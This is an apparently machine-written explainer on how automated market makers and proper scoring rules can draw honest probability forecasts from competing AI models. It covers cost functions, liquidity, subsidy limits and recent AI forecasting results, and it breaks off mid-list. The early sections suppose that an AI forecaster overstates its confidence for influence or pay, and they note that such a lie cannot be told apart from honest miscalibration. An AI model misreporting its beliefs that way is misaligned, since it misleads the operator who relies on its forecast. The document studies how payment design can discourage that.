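# Designing automated market makers to elicit honest forecasts from competing AI systems

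## How a payment rule can reward honest forecasts

An automated market maker is a computer program that buys and sells bets on a question at prices it calculates with a formula. The price is also a forecast. If a bet that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 70 cents, the market's forecast is that the event has about a 70% chance of happening. Economists and computer scientists devised these programs for human traders, but the mathematics doesn't require the traders to be human, so an AI model can trade too.

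The operator runs the market, pays for it and wants the forecast. Suppose an operator needs a single probability that a regulator will approve a certain drug by June, and can ask several AI models. One is strong on the medical literature, another can query a private database of trial results, and the rest search the news. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) studies this situation when the models come from independent services. The operator cannot see what information each model has, and a service may overstate its confidence to gain influence or money.

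A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, so a yes-or-no question needs only one. A forecast is *honest* if it equals the model's belief, meaning the probability the model reaches from its training and information and would use to choose between bets. It is *accurate* if it compares well with the actual outcome, and *aggregated* if it matches the forecast of someone who had all the models' information. A payment rule acts most directly on honesty. An honest forecast can still be inaccurate if the model is badly informed, and several honest models can still leave the operator without an aggregated forecast.

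### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and the operator can pay the forecaster according to that number after the event. S(p, q) is the score that a forecaster with belief q expects from reporting p. The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) traces the idea to statistical papers by Brier, Good, McCarthy and Savage, published between 1950 and 1971.

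Two strictly proper rules do most of the work in this field. For a yes-or-no question on which the forecaster reports p:

- The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not.
- The quadratic score is −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. The Brier score is the same quantity without the minus sign, so a lower Brier score is better.

Suppose a model estimates that the drug has an 80% chance of approval. If it reports 80%, its score will be ln 0.8 = −0.223 if the drug is approved and ln 0.2 = −1.609 if it is not, for an expected score of −0.500. If it reports 95%, the two scores become −0.051 and −2.996, and the expected score drops to −0.640. Exaggerating raises the score by 0.172 if the drug is approved and lowers it by 1.386 if it is not. The increase is four times as likely as the decrease, but too small to make up for it.

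| Report (belief is 80%) | Expected log score | Expected quadratic score | Expected pay under a naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.592 | −0.2000 | 0.56 |
| 80% | −0.500 | −0.1600 | 0.68 |
| 95% | −0.640 | −0.1825 | 0.77 |
| 100% | minus infinity | −0.2000 | 0.80 |

The naive rule in the last column pays the forecaster the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. This rule is improper because the forecaster can expect to earn the most by claiming certainty in the outcome it thinks most likely.

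*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which presents a benchmark of AI forecasters, gives a one-line proof that the quadratic score rewards honest forecasts. The expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report p, and the first is zero only when p = q. For the log score, the slope of the expected score with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is positive when p is below q, zero when p = q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest at p = q.

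Two differences between the rules matter to whoever pays. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, while the quadratic score, when there are more than two outcomes, also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the others. The log score can also fall without limit, as the bottom row of the table shows, whereas the quadratic score of a yes-or-no forecast never falls below −1.

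The guarantee covers a forecaster that maximises its expected payment, is risk-neutral and has no other interest in the outcome or in what the operator does with the forecast. The payment rule gives such a forecaster an incentive to be honest, but it does not detect lies. A model that believes 80% and reports 95% expects a quadratic score of −0.1825. A second model that sincerely believes and reports 95% for events that happen 80% of the time averages the same score over many questions. The operator sees the same record in both cases and cannot tell which model was lying.

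Accuracy depends on both calibration and resolution, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which splits the average Brier score into the uncertainty of the questions plus the forecaster's calibration error, minus its resolution. Suppose half the events in a large set happen. A model that answers 50% every time is well calibrated but has no resolution, and it scores 0.25. A model that sorts the questions into two equal groups, forecasts 80% for one and 20% for the other, and is right about both frequencies scores 0.16. The overconfident model sorts them just as well but forecasts 95% and 5%. It scores 0.1825, which is still better than the model that always answers 50%. All three models may be reporting what they believe, even though their scores differ.

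### Why the operator should not simply score each model

With a strictly proper rule in hand, the operator could ask every model separately and pay each for its score. Two things go wrong.

Scoring each model separately against a fixed baseline means paying repeatedly for the same information. Suppose the operator pays each model $100 times the improvement in log score over a report of 50%. A model that believes 80% then expects to earn about $19. If ten models have read the same press report and all arrive at 80%, the operator expects to pay about $193 for it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have agents commit to a forecast in encrypted form and reveal it only after the deadline. This stops agents from copying a competitor's answer, but the operator can still pay two agents for information from the same source.

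The operator also has to combine the answers into one forecast, which should depend on whether the models share evidence as well as on what they report. Suppose approval seemed to have a 50% chance beforehand, and two models now both honestly report 80%. If their evidence is independent given the true answer, each model's evidence multiplies the odds by four, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the forecast should be 94%. If both based their answers on the same press report, the forecast should be 80%. Averaging the answers gives 80% in both cases.

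Weighting the models does not solve this problem, and good weights are hard to obtain. Luo and colleagues point out that weights based on stated confidence are unreliable when models are badly calibrated, and that they encourage exaggeration. Weights based on track records are safer but take longer to establish. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting, with 80% probability, that an agent's Brier score beats the market's by 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions, and that an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. Yet the choice of which models to include can matter a lot. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the humans, and the team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

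### One price instead of many reports

A market deals with both problems by having the models revise a single shared forecast. The operator offers a security, a bet that pays $1 if the drug wins approval by June and nothing otherwise, and the market maker opens at 50 cents. Each model is now a trader. One that believes 80% expects to gain on every share it buys below 80 cents. Its purchases push the price up, and its reason to buy runs out when the price reaches 80 cents. (The formula behind the price is the cost function, most often that of the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which comes from the log score.)

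A second model that has read the same press report has nothing to gain by trading, because the price already matches its own estimate. A third model, which has the private trial database, infers from the 80-cent price that somebody has good news. It adds its own evidence and buys until the price reaches 94 cents, which the operator reads as a 94% forecast.

Robin Hanson introduced this kind of market, called a market scoring rule, in 2003. In effect, the operator pays each trader the score of the forecast it leaves behind, minus the score of the forecast it found. Each score added for one trader is subtracted for the next, so the intermediate scores cancel. The operator's total payment is the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score, however many models trade. Duplicate models add nothing to this total, and a trader that makes the forecast worse should expect to lose money.

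*Foresight Arena* applies the same subtraction to single forecasts. If the market price is 60%, an agent reports 80% and the event happens, the agent's "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier score (0.16) minus the agent's (0.04), or 0.12. An agent that repeats the market price scores zero.

The market leaves the traders to combine the information themselves. The third model had to infer what the others might know from the price alone, and a worse reasoner would have arrived at a different number. The argument for honesty also assumes that a trader considers only its current trade, since one that plans several trades ahead can sometimes profit by withholding information.

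### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

Eliciting honest forecasts is worthwhile only if the models' forecasts are informative. On ordinary questions with a clear answer and a date, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson reports a 0.26-point gap between ten professionals and the ten best bots, which is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was in first place in the summer Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both people and bots, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.

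The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Several AI systems on the ForecastBench leaderboard are statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that humans and current models have answered entirely different questions. Hatch's company sells human forecasts, but this is a fair criticism of ForecastBench. It applies less to Wilson's head-to-head comparison, although Hatch does not count Metaculus's professionals as superforecasters.

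AI systems may not match top human forecasters on every kind of question an operator might ask. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?"), and that experts still place AI below the top superforecasters on these questions.

Beating a market price is harder than matching a person. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current price or crowd forecast for half of its questions, which come from four platforms, of which only Polymarket is a real-money exchange. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entries in August and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen. After correction for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it. Many of those entries are old or weak models, so the count is a poor guide to the frontier. The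 best AI system, from Cassi AI, did beat the price when tested on its own (p = 0.004), and so did the superforecasters (p = 0.017). The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on an index where a constant answer of 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.93 by copying it. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) likewise found that every model it tested with access to the price, up to Claude Opus 4.5, converged on the crowd without reliably beating it. In an operator's market, such a model would earn nothing and add nothing unless it had information that the price did not yet reflect.

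AI agents already trade with real money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March 2026. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where the same models traded for the last month of that period, they lost only 1.1% on average. The models were of the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 generation, well behind the best models of December 2026. The losses are also an imperfect measure of forecasting skill, because profit depends on the timing and size of bets as well as on the forecast probabilities. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which ran an agent on a live Polymarket account, separates forecasting from trading by holding the forecaster fixed and testing only how the agent turns forecasts into trades.

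Ordinary investors can also use such agents. In September 2026 the brokerage app Public began letting customers' AI agents trade on Kalshi, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The agent turns a customer's request into fixed rules, and once the customer approves them, it cannot trade outside those rules.

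## Choosing the securities and the cost function

Before trading opens, the operator has to choose which securities to sell and how their prices will respond to purchases. A model can trade on its forecast of an event only if some security's payoff depends on that event. The cost function sets the prices, so it determines how much a model earns by correcting a slightly wrong forecast.

### Which bets to sell

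The simplest design has one security for each possible outcome. If a regulator can approve a drug, reject it or postpone the decision, the market has three securities, and their prices form a full probability forecast.

This becomes impractical when there are very many outcomes. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, let the operator sell any small set of securities with bounded payoffs. Their example is a satellite that will fall somewhere on Earth. There are infinitely many possible landing points, but the market has only three securities, one for each coordinate. The prices give the traders' average for each coordinate. Very different sets of probabilities can have the same averages, so the operator would need another security to learn the chance that the satellite lands in the sea.

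When questions are related, the operator can run a separate market for each or combine them in a joint market. Suppose it wants to know whether a drug's trial will succeed and whether the regulator will then approve the drug. It can run two yes-or-no markets. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) points out that this is the same as running one market whose cost function is the sum of the two markets' cost functions. A model that learns of the trial's failure then has to trade twice, because a purchase in one market does not move the price in the other. A joint market could have three securities: "succeeds and approved", "succeeds but not approved" and "fails". A trade in any of them moves all three prices. The choice of securities also affects whether traders can settle on a price that leaves out part of what they know, which cannot happen if the securities are separable.

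### How a trade works

The market maker keeps a list q = (q₁, …, qₙ) of how many shares of each security it has sold. A trader asks for a bundle r, which lists how many shares of each to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The trader pays C(q + r) − C(q), where C is the cost function, and the market maker's list becomes q + r. After the event, each share of the security that came true pays $1. Below, p stands for prices and π for a trader's belief.

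The price of security i is the partial derivative ∂C/∂qᵢ, which is the cost per share of a very small purchase. The vector of prices is the gradient of C. A larger purchase moves the price as it proceeds, so the trader pays, per share, an average of the prices along the way.

The LMSR has these formulas:

- C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b)
- pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100, q = (0, 0) before anyone trades, both prices are 0.50, and C = 100 ln 2 = 69.31. If a model buys 40.55 Yes shares, C rises to 100 ln 2.5 = 91.63. The model pays the difference, $22.31, or about 55 cents a share, and the price of Yes rises to 0.60.

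The market can open at a price other than 0.50. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives a version for a single security, C(q) = b ln(exp((q + a)/b) + 1), where a sets the opening price. With b = 100, setting a = −138.6 opens the market at 0.20.

### What the cost function must do

Abernethy and colleagues begin with a market maker that may charge whatever it likes, and then impose five conditions.

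The cost of a bundle must not depend on how the trader splits the purchase. This condition, called path independence, guarantees that a cost function exists. Without it, a model could save money by splitting its order strategically, and the operator would be paying for that strategy instead of information.

C must have a well-defined slope everywhere so that prices always exist. The function C(q) = max(q₁, q₂) doesn't, because it has a kink at (0, 0). There, the first share of Yes costs $1, while a trader that sells a share of Yes receives nothing. A model that assigns Yes a probability of 80% would make neither trade, so the operator would learn nothing from it.

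Buying a bundle of securities must also never lower its price. This condition makes C convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward. If it did, a model with a fixed belief could expect to profit from either buying or selling the same security, so the operator couldn't infer much from a purchase.

The fourth condition rules out riskless profit. With one security per outcome, prices must be at least zero and add up to 1. If Yes and No both cost 45 cents, a model that knows nothing about the question can buy one of each for about 90 cents and collect $1.

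Finally, traders must be able to move the prices to match any belief, or arbitrarily close to it. If the price of Yes could never exceed 90 cents, a trader that knew the answer was Yes could keep buying forever, gaining at least 10 cents a share, and the operator's loss would have no limit. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the loss is unbounded whenever the permitted prices leave out one of the possible payoffs.

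They also show that the operator can relax the ban on riskless profit more safely. If the market opens at consistent prices, allowing inconsistent ones later does not raise the operator's worst-case loss. Any riskless profit comes from the traders that pushed the prices out of line.

Together, the conditions imply that C is convex and that the reachable prices are exactly the weighted averages of the securities' possible payoffs. With one security per outcome, these prices are all the possible probability forecasts. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, recall a related result. An automated market maker that sells outcome securities for cash must be a cost-function market maker if it is path independent, can reach every forecast, and rewards honesty by giving each trader its highest expected payment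 for moving the forecast to its belief. An operator that wants these properties must therefore use a cost function, but it still has many to choose from.

### Building a cost function from a penalty

Abernethy and colleagues reduce the choice to a single function R:

C(q) = sup over p of [p·q − R(p)]

Here p ranges over the permitted price lists, p·q is the sum of each price times the shares sold, and "sup" means the largest value the bracketed expression can take (or approach). R must be strictly convex, like a bowl with no flat parts. Any such R on the right set of prices produces a cost function that meets all five conditions, and the market price is the p that makes the bracketed expression largest. Conversely, standard convex analysis shows that every such cost function comes from some R.

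In the formula, the term p·q favors high prices for the securities that have sold most, while R is a penalty that keeps prices away from extremes (machine-learning researchers would call it a regularizer). Without the penalty, the best-selling security would have a price of 1 and C would be max(q₁, …, qₙ), the function with the kink.

For the LMSR, the penalty is R(p) = b Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. This is b times the negative of entropy, a measure of how evenly a forecast spreads its probability. To find the price, maximize Σ pᵢqᵢ − b Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ subject to the prices adding up to 1. With a multiplier λ for that constraint, the slope is zero when

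qᵢ − b(ln pᵢ + 1) − λ = 0.

So pᵢ is proportional to exp(qᵢ/b), and dividing by the total gives the LMSR price. Taking logs gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − b ln Σ exp(qⱼ/b). Substituting this into the bracket cancels every pᵢqᵢ and leaves b ln Σ exp(qⱼ/b), the LMSR cost function.

The quadratic market maker uses the penalty R(p) = b Σ pᵢ². The same steps give pᵢ = 1/n + (qᵢ − q̄)/(2b), where q̄ is the average number of shares sold per security. On a yes-or-no question, the price of Yes is 1/2 + (q_Yes − q_No)/(4b), which is linear in q_Yes − q_No. These formulas hold only until a price reaches zero. After that, the maximization keeps that price at zero, whereas the formulas would make it negative.

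### Paying by score instead of by share

Under the market scoring rule, a trader that changes the forecast from p to p′ receives sᵢ(p′) − sᵢ(p) if outcome i happens, where s is a proper scoring rule. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, noted that this rule acts as a market maker with a record of "net sales so far", and derived the LMSR price from the log score.

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, prove how general the match is. Under mild smoothness conditions, every strictly proper scoring rule pairs with exactly one convex cost function, and the link between them is

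R(p) = Σ pᵢ sᵢ(p).

The penalty at p is the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p. As long as all prices are positive, a trade that moves prices from p to q earns the same profit in both markets, whatever the outcome.

For the log score, this takes one line to check. The LMSR formulas give b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). A trader that moves the shares from q to q′ therefore earns, if outcome i happens,

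(q′ᵢ − qᵢ) − (C(q′) − C(q)) = b ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ).

The left side is the payout on the shares minus their cost, and the right side is the improvement in log score. This equivalence is convenient with language models because a model can output a probability and the program can calculate the corresponding number of shares.

### Why a trader moves the price to its belief

Consider a risk-neutral, myopic trader, one that maximizes the expected profit of its current trade and ignores any later ones. If its belief is π, it expects a bundle r to pay π·r, so its expected profit is

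F(r) = π·r − C(q + r) + C(q).

Because C is convex, any point where F has zero slope is a maximum. The slope is π minus the new prices, so it is zero exactly when the new prices equal π. The trader therefore does best by trading until the prices match its belief, wherever they started.

More than one bundle can move the prices to the trader's beliefs, because adding one share of every security costs exactly $1 and pays exactly $1, which leaves the prices and the profit unchanged. In an LMSR, the expected profit of the best trade is b Σ πᵢ ln(πᵢ/pᵢ), where π is the trader's belief and p is the price before the trade. This profit is zero only if the price already equals the belief. A trader that is completely certain of an outcome has no best trade, because no finite purchase raises an LMSR price to 1.

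### Three models in one market

Suppose three models trade in turn in an LMSR with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50. Model A's probability estimate when it trades is 0.60, model B's is 0.80 and model C's is 0.70. Each model moves the price to its estimate.

| Model | Price of Yes | Yes shares bought | Amount paid | Profit if Yes | Profit if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.3 | +$18.2 | −$22.3 |
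| B | 0.60 to 0.80 | 98.1 | $69.3 | +$28.8 | −$69.3 |
| C | 0.80 to 0.70 | −53.9 | −$40.5 | −$13.4 | +$40.5 |
| Total | 0.50 to 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.1 | +$33.6 | −$51.1 |

Model C sells shares it doesn't own. It receives $40.5 at once and owes $53.9 if the answer is Yes. Buying 53.9 No shares for $13.4 would have had the same result.

If the answer is Yes, the operator has collected $51.1 and owes $84.7, so it loses $33.6. As with any market scoring rule, this loss depends only on the first and last prices, and here it equals 100 ln(0.7/0.5). If the answer is No, the operator keeps the $51.1, which equals −100 ln(0.3/0.5). The traders lose money as a group in that case because they moved the price away from the correct answer.

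Model B's trade has an expected profit of $9.15, given its belief of 80%. Stopping at 0.70 would reduce that to $6.58, and going on to 0.90 would reduce it to $4.71. Model C loses money if the answer is Yes, but given its own belief, its trade had an expected profit of $2.82.

The proof also assumes that the trader can afford the best trade. With only $20 to lose, model B would have to stop at 0.67, and the operator would not know whether that was its forecast or the limit of its budget. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) shows that the problem gets worse with three or more outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, a trader short of money at least moves the price straight toward its belief. With more outcomes, no smooth scoring rule guarantees even this, and traders with different beliefs can make the same report. The paper proposes a modified rule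 under which each trader deposits its budget in advance. The simplest precaution is to give every model enough money for the largest move the operator wants to allow.

A model that follows a fixed betting rule may also leave the price short of its belief or push it too far. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) runs an LMSR with b = 100 and ten language-model agents, each of which starts with $100 and keeps its winnings from one question to the next. An agent bets only if its confidence exceeds the price, and it spends a share of its wealth equal to the gap, up to 95%. Under this rule, an agent with $100 that is 80% confident and sees a price of 0.50 spends $30 and moves the price to 0.63. With $400, it would spend $120 and push the price to 0.85, past its own belief. The final price therefore depends partly on each agent's accumulated wealth. The paper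 describes the rule as a heuristic, not the optimal strategy. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, lets AI traders with £1,000 each choose their own trades in an LMSR, and uses the price a myopic trader would choose as a benchmark.

### Logarithmic or quadratic

With b = 100, the logarithmic and quadratic market makers respond almost identically to trades near a price of 0.50. They differ near the extremes, so raising the price from 0.50 to close to 1 takes a different number of Yes shares in each.

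| New price of Yes | Logarithmic, b = 100 | Quadratic, b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 120 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160 |
| 0.99 | 459.5 | 196 |
| 1.00 | no finite number | 200 |

*A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023) uses the penalty to explain the difference. It defines liquidity at price p as the number of shares needed per unit of price movement, and shows that for two outcomes this equals the second derivative of the penalty. The logarithmic market maker's liquidity is b/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The quadratic market maker's liquidity is 4b at every price.

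This affects how much a trader earns for a small correction. Suppose the right price is one percentage point higher than the current one. At 0.50, a model that corrects the price earns about 2 cents on average in either market. At 0.98, it still earns 2 cents in the quadratic market but 31 cents in the logarithmic one. If the operator asks about rare events, where the difference between 1% and 2% matters, the logarithmic market gives models a much stronger incentive to be accurate. It also exposes them to larger losses. A model that moves the price from 0.50 to 0.99 and is wrong loses $391 in the logarithmic market and $146 in the quadratic one.

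Joint markets are another reason to use the logarithmic rule. Suppose the prices in the drug market are 0.40 for "succeeds and approved", 0.10 for "succeeds but not approved" and 0.50 for "fails". One model has good information about the regulator but none about the trial. To raise the market's probability of approval after a successful trial from 80% to 90%, it buys the first security and sells the second in amounts that cost nothing overall. If the trial fails, the model neither gains nor loses.

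In the LMSR, this trade leaves the chance of success at 50%, because b ln p for "fails" equals the number of "fails" shares minus C, and the trade changes neither. In the quadratic market, the same bet lowers the chance of success to 48%, even though the model had no forecast for it and took no risk on it. Hanson proves in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule avoids such side effects. This makes it the natural default when the models have different specialties, because another model would otherwise have to detect the accidental change and trade to undo it.

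### The link with cryptocurrency exchanges

Automated market makers are now common on cryptocurrency exchanges, where they trade one token for another. *The Geometry of Constant Function Market Makers* (Angeris, Chitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the most popular design, in which the exchange holds reserves of several assets and accepts any trade that leaves a certain function of the reserves unchanged. On Uniswap, the best-known example, this function is in effect the product of the two reserves.

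Frongillo and colleagues prove that these exchanges and cost-function markets are equivalent. The key step removes cash from the prediction market. One share of every security is always worth exactly $1 in total, so traders can pay with such bundles instead. The Uniswap rule then becomes the cost function

C(q) = ½(q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²)),

where k depends on the opening reserves. With k = 100, the price near 0.50 moves about as fast as in the table above, but it takes 985 shares to reach 0.99, more than twice as many as in the LMSR.

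Each such exchange therefore corresponds to a proper scoring rule, so an operator could run a forecasting market on existing exchange software and still give myopic traders a reason to be honest. However, the theorem covers only exchanges with no fees and fixed liquidity. With a fee, a trader prefers not to trade when the price is close to its belief.

### When there are too many outcomes to list

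The number of outcomes in a joint market grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰ combined outcomes, slightly more than a billion, and the sum in the LMSR formula has a term for each. Ten candidates can finish in 3,628,800 different orders. Abernethy and colleagues note that pricing bets of the form "candidate A beats candidate B" in an LMSR is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast method.

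The computing time per trade depends heavily on which combinations the operator sells. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (Hossain, Wang and Yu, 2024) shows that an LMSR can avoid going through all n outcomes at each trade only if the securities have a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of outcomes for which the securities can pick out every subset. For bets that a number will fall within an interval, it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. The computing time per trade grows with the logarithm of n for these bets and with the square root of n for bets on rectangles in two dimensions. If traders can bet on any logical combination of K yes-or-no questions, no method avoids work on the order of 2ᴷ.

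The quadratic rule has a speed advantage for two-dimensional bets. Hossain and colleagues give a quadratic market maker whose time per trade grows only as a power of log n. A comparably fast LMSR would imply a way to multiply matrices faster than any known algorithm. An operator with a very fine two-dimensional grid might therefore accept the quadratic rule's side effects.

The market maker also has to set up its data structure before trading begins. Csikós and Mustafa (2026) reduce the setup time for both rules in *Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications*. For a two-dimensional market with about n securities and n outcomes, their method cuts it from roughly n³ to roughly n², while the time per trade stays the same.

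For the candidate rankings, Abernethy and colleagues keep the same bets but relax the constraints on prices. Their market maker checks only that prices meet some simpler requirements, not that they are consistent with some set of probabilities over all the rankings. For instance, the prices of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" must add up to at least 1, because at least one of the three must be true. With up to four candidates, these requirements guarantee consistency. With more, prices can be inconsistent, and a trader that finds an inconsistency can make a riskless profit at the other traders' expense. This does not increase the operator's worst-case loss, though some of the trading profit may go to models that have no information about the candidates but are good at finding inconsistencies.

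## Setting the subsidy and the liquidity

In an LMSR, the liquidity parameter b sets both how much the operator can lose and how many shares it takes to move the price. The operator should expect to lose money, because the loss is what it pays for the forecast. Chen and Pennock (2007) add in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that the loss gives traders a reason to take part. Without that loss, trading only moves money from one trader to another, and a well-informed model should be suspicious when another well-informed model wants to bet against it.

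### The most the operator can lose

Suppose trading takes the share counts from q⁰ to qᵀ. However many trades this takes, the operator collects C(qᵀ) − C(q⁰) in total, because the intermediate terms cancel. If outcome i happens, it owes $1 for each share of security i it has sold, so its loss is

(qᵢᵀ − qᵢ⁰) − (C(qᵀ) − C(q⁰)).

In an LMSR, qᵢ − C(q) equals b ln pᵢ. The loss is therefore b ln pᵢᵀ − b ln pᵢ⁰, the last forecast's score minus the first's. The final price cannot exceed 1, so b ln pᵢᵀ is at most zero and the loss is at most b ln(1/pᵢ⁰). If the market opens with equal prices for N outcomes, the worst-case loss is b ln N, however many trades there are.

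The same argument works for any penalty R. Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026) give the general bound in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*. If no shares are outstanding at the start, the market maker loses at most the highest value of R at a forecast of complete certainty minus the lowest value of R anywhere. For the LMSR, R is zero at certainty and −b ln N at equal prices, so the bound is again b ln N. For the quadratic market maker, the two values are b and b/N, so the worst-case loss is b(N − 1)/N.

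### A budget for fifty questions

Suppose the operator has $1,000 for 50 yes-or-no questions, all opening at 0.50. It can afford to lose $20 on each, so b can be at most 20/ln 2, or about 28.9.

The operator will usually spend less than this. If the final prices are all 80% or 20% and are well calibrated, the expected loss is $5.56 per question, or $278 in total. If only the expected loss has to stay within $1,000, the operator could set b at about 104, but it could then lose up to about $3,600.

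These figures assume that trading stops before the answer becomes public. If the market stays open, traders will push the price to almost 1 after the announcement, and the loss will approach the full $20. On average, $14.44 of that will go to whichever model reads the news first, and the operator will learn nothing useful from its trades.

The worst-case loss also depends on the opening price. A question that opens at 5% can lose the operator up to b ln 20, or about 3b, if it resolves Yes. A $20 limit on that loss allows a b of only about 6.7. The expected loss is much smaller, at most 0.2b if the 5% is well calibrated. An operator with many such questions may prefer to budget for the average loss and keep a reserve.

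Combining questions in a joint market does not increase the worst-case loss; the obstacle is computing time. A joint market on fifty yes-or-no questions has 2⁵⁰ outcomes, so its worst-case loss is b ln 2⁵⁰. This equals 50 × b ln 2, the total for fifty separate markets with the same b.

If the currency is only a reward used in training, a larger b costs the operator no money. It multiplies every profit and loss by the same factor, which the developer can undo by rescaling the reward. The bound then limits the traders' combined reward. The choice of b still matters if the models have limited balances or avoid risk, because its effect depends on its size relative to what they are willing to stake.

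### What a different cost function would buy

The operator could also spend its $20 per question on a market maker that spreads liquidity differently across prices. If the answer is Yes, the operator loses 1 − p on each share of Yes it sold at price p. When trading has pushed the price from its opening value to 1, the total loss is the sum, over the prices in between, of 1 − p times the number of shares sold at each price. A market maker that sells more shares at every price must therefore have a larger worst-case loss. Chen and Pennock prove more generally that, for a fixed loss limit, no market maker is more liquid than another at every price.

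The table compares three market makers for a yes-or-no question that opens at 0.50, each with a worst-case loss of $20. It shows roughly how many shares it takes to move the price by one percentage point.

| Market maker | At 0.50 | At 0.90 | At 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, b = 40 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| LMSR, b = 28.9 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 14.7 |
| Constant product (Uniswap rule), k = 20 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 36.4 |

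The quadratic rule needs the smallest subsidy to guarantee a given minimum liquidity at all prices. The other two rules use more of the subsidy to reward accuracy about near-certain events.

Commercial platforms have other reasons for their choice of market maker. Shabashev (2025), in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, notes that the forecasting site Manifold uses a variant of the constant-product rule. He argues that a single b is hard to set for thousands of user-created markets of different sizes, and that ordinary users find the LMSR less intuitive. Neither problem matters much to an operator that writes its own questions for AI traders.

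### Too little liquidity and too much

A risk-neutral, myopic trader with enough money moves the price to its belief whatever b is, so b affects only how much that trader earns. Real models may have small budgets, follow fixed betting rules or avoid risk, and then b also affects the forecast. The table shows a yes-or-no LMSR that opens at 0.50.

| b | Worst-case loss | Price after a $10 purchase of Yes | Cost of raising the price to 0.80 | Expected profit from doing so, if the belief is 80% |
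|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.5 | 0.93 | $4.6 | $1.0 |
| 28.9 | $20 | 0.65 | $26.4 | $5.6 |
| 100 | $69 | 0.55 | $91.6 | $19.3 |
| 500 | $347 | 0.51 | $458 | $96.4 |

One careless $10 bet takes the price to 0.93 when b = 5, but when b = 500, a model with only $10 can hardly affect the forecast, even if it is sure of the answer.

A small b also makes the price jump around when traders keep disagreeing, so the operator's forecast depends on who happened to trade last. *A Bayesian Market Maker* (Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2012) gives a formula for the size of these jumps. If traders buy and sell 20 shares at a time around a price of 0.50, the price after a purchase is 33 percentage points above the price after a sale when b = 28.9, and 10 points above it when b = 100.

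### Three sources of error

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, make this trade-off precise. They assume that each trader has a noisy estimate of the true probabilities and avoids risk to a fixed degree, and they split the gap between the truth and the current price into three parts:

- Sampling error is the gap between the truth and the price the traders would settle on if they traded only with each other.
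- Market-maker bias is the gap between that price and the one they settle on when they trade with the market maker.
- Convergence error is the gap between that second price and the current one, because trading has not finished.

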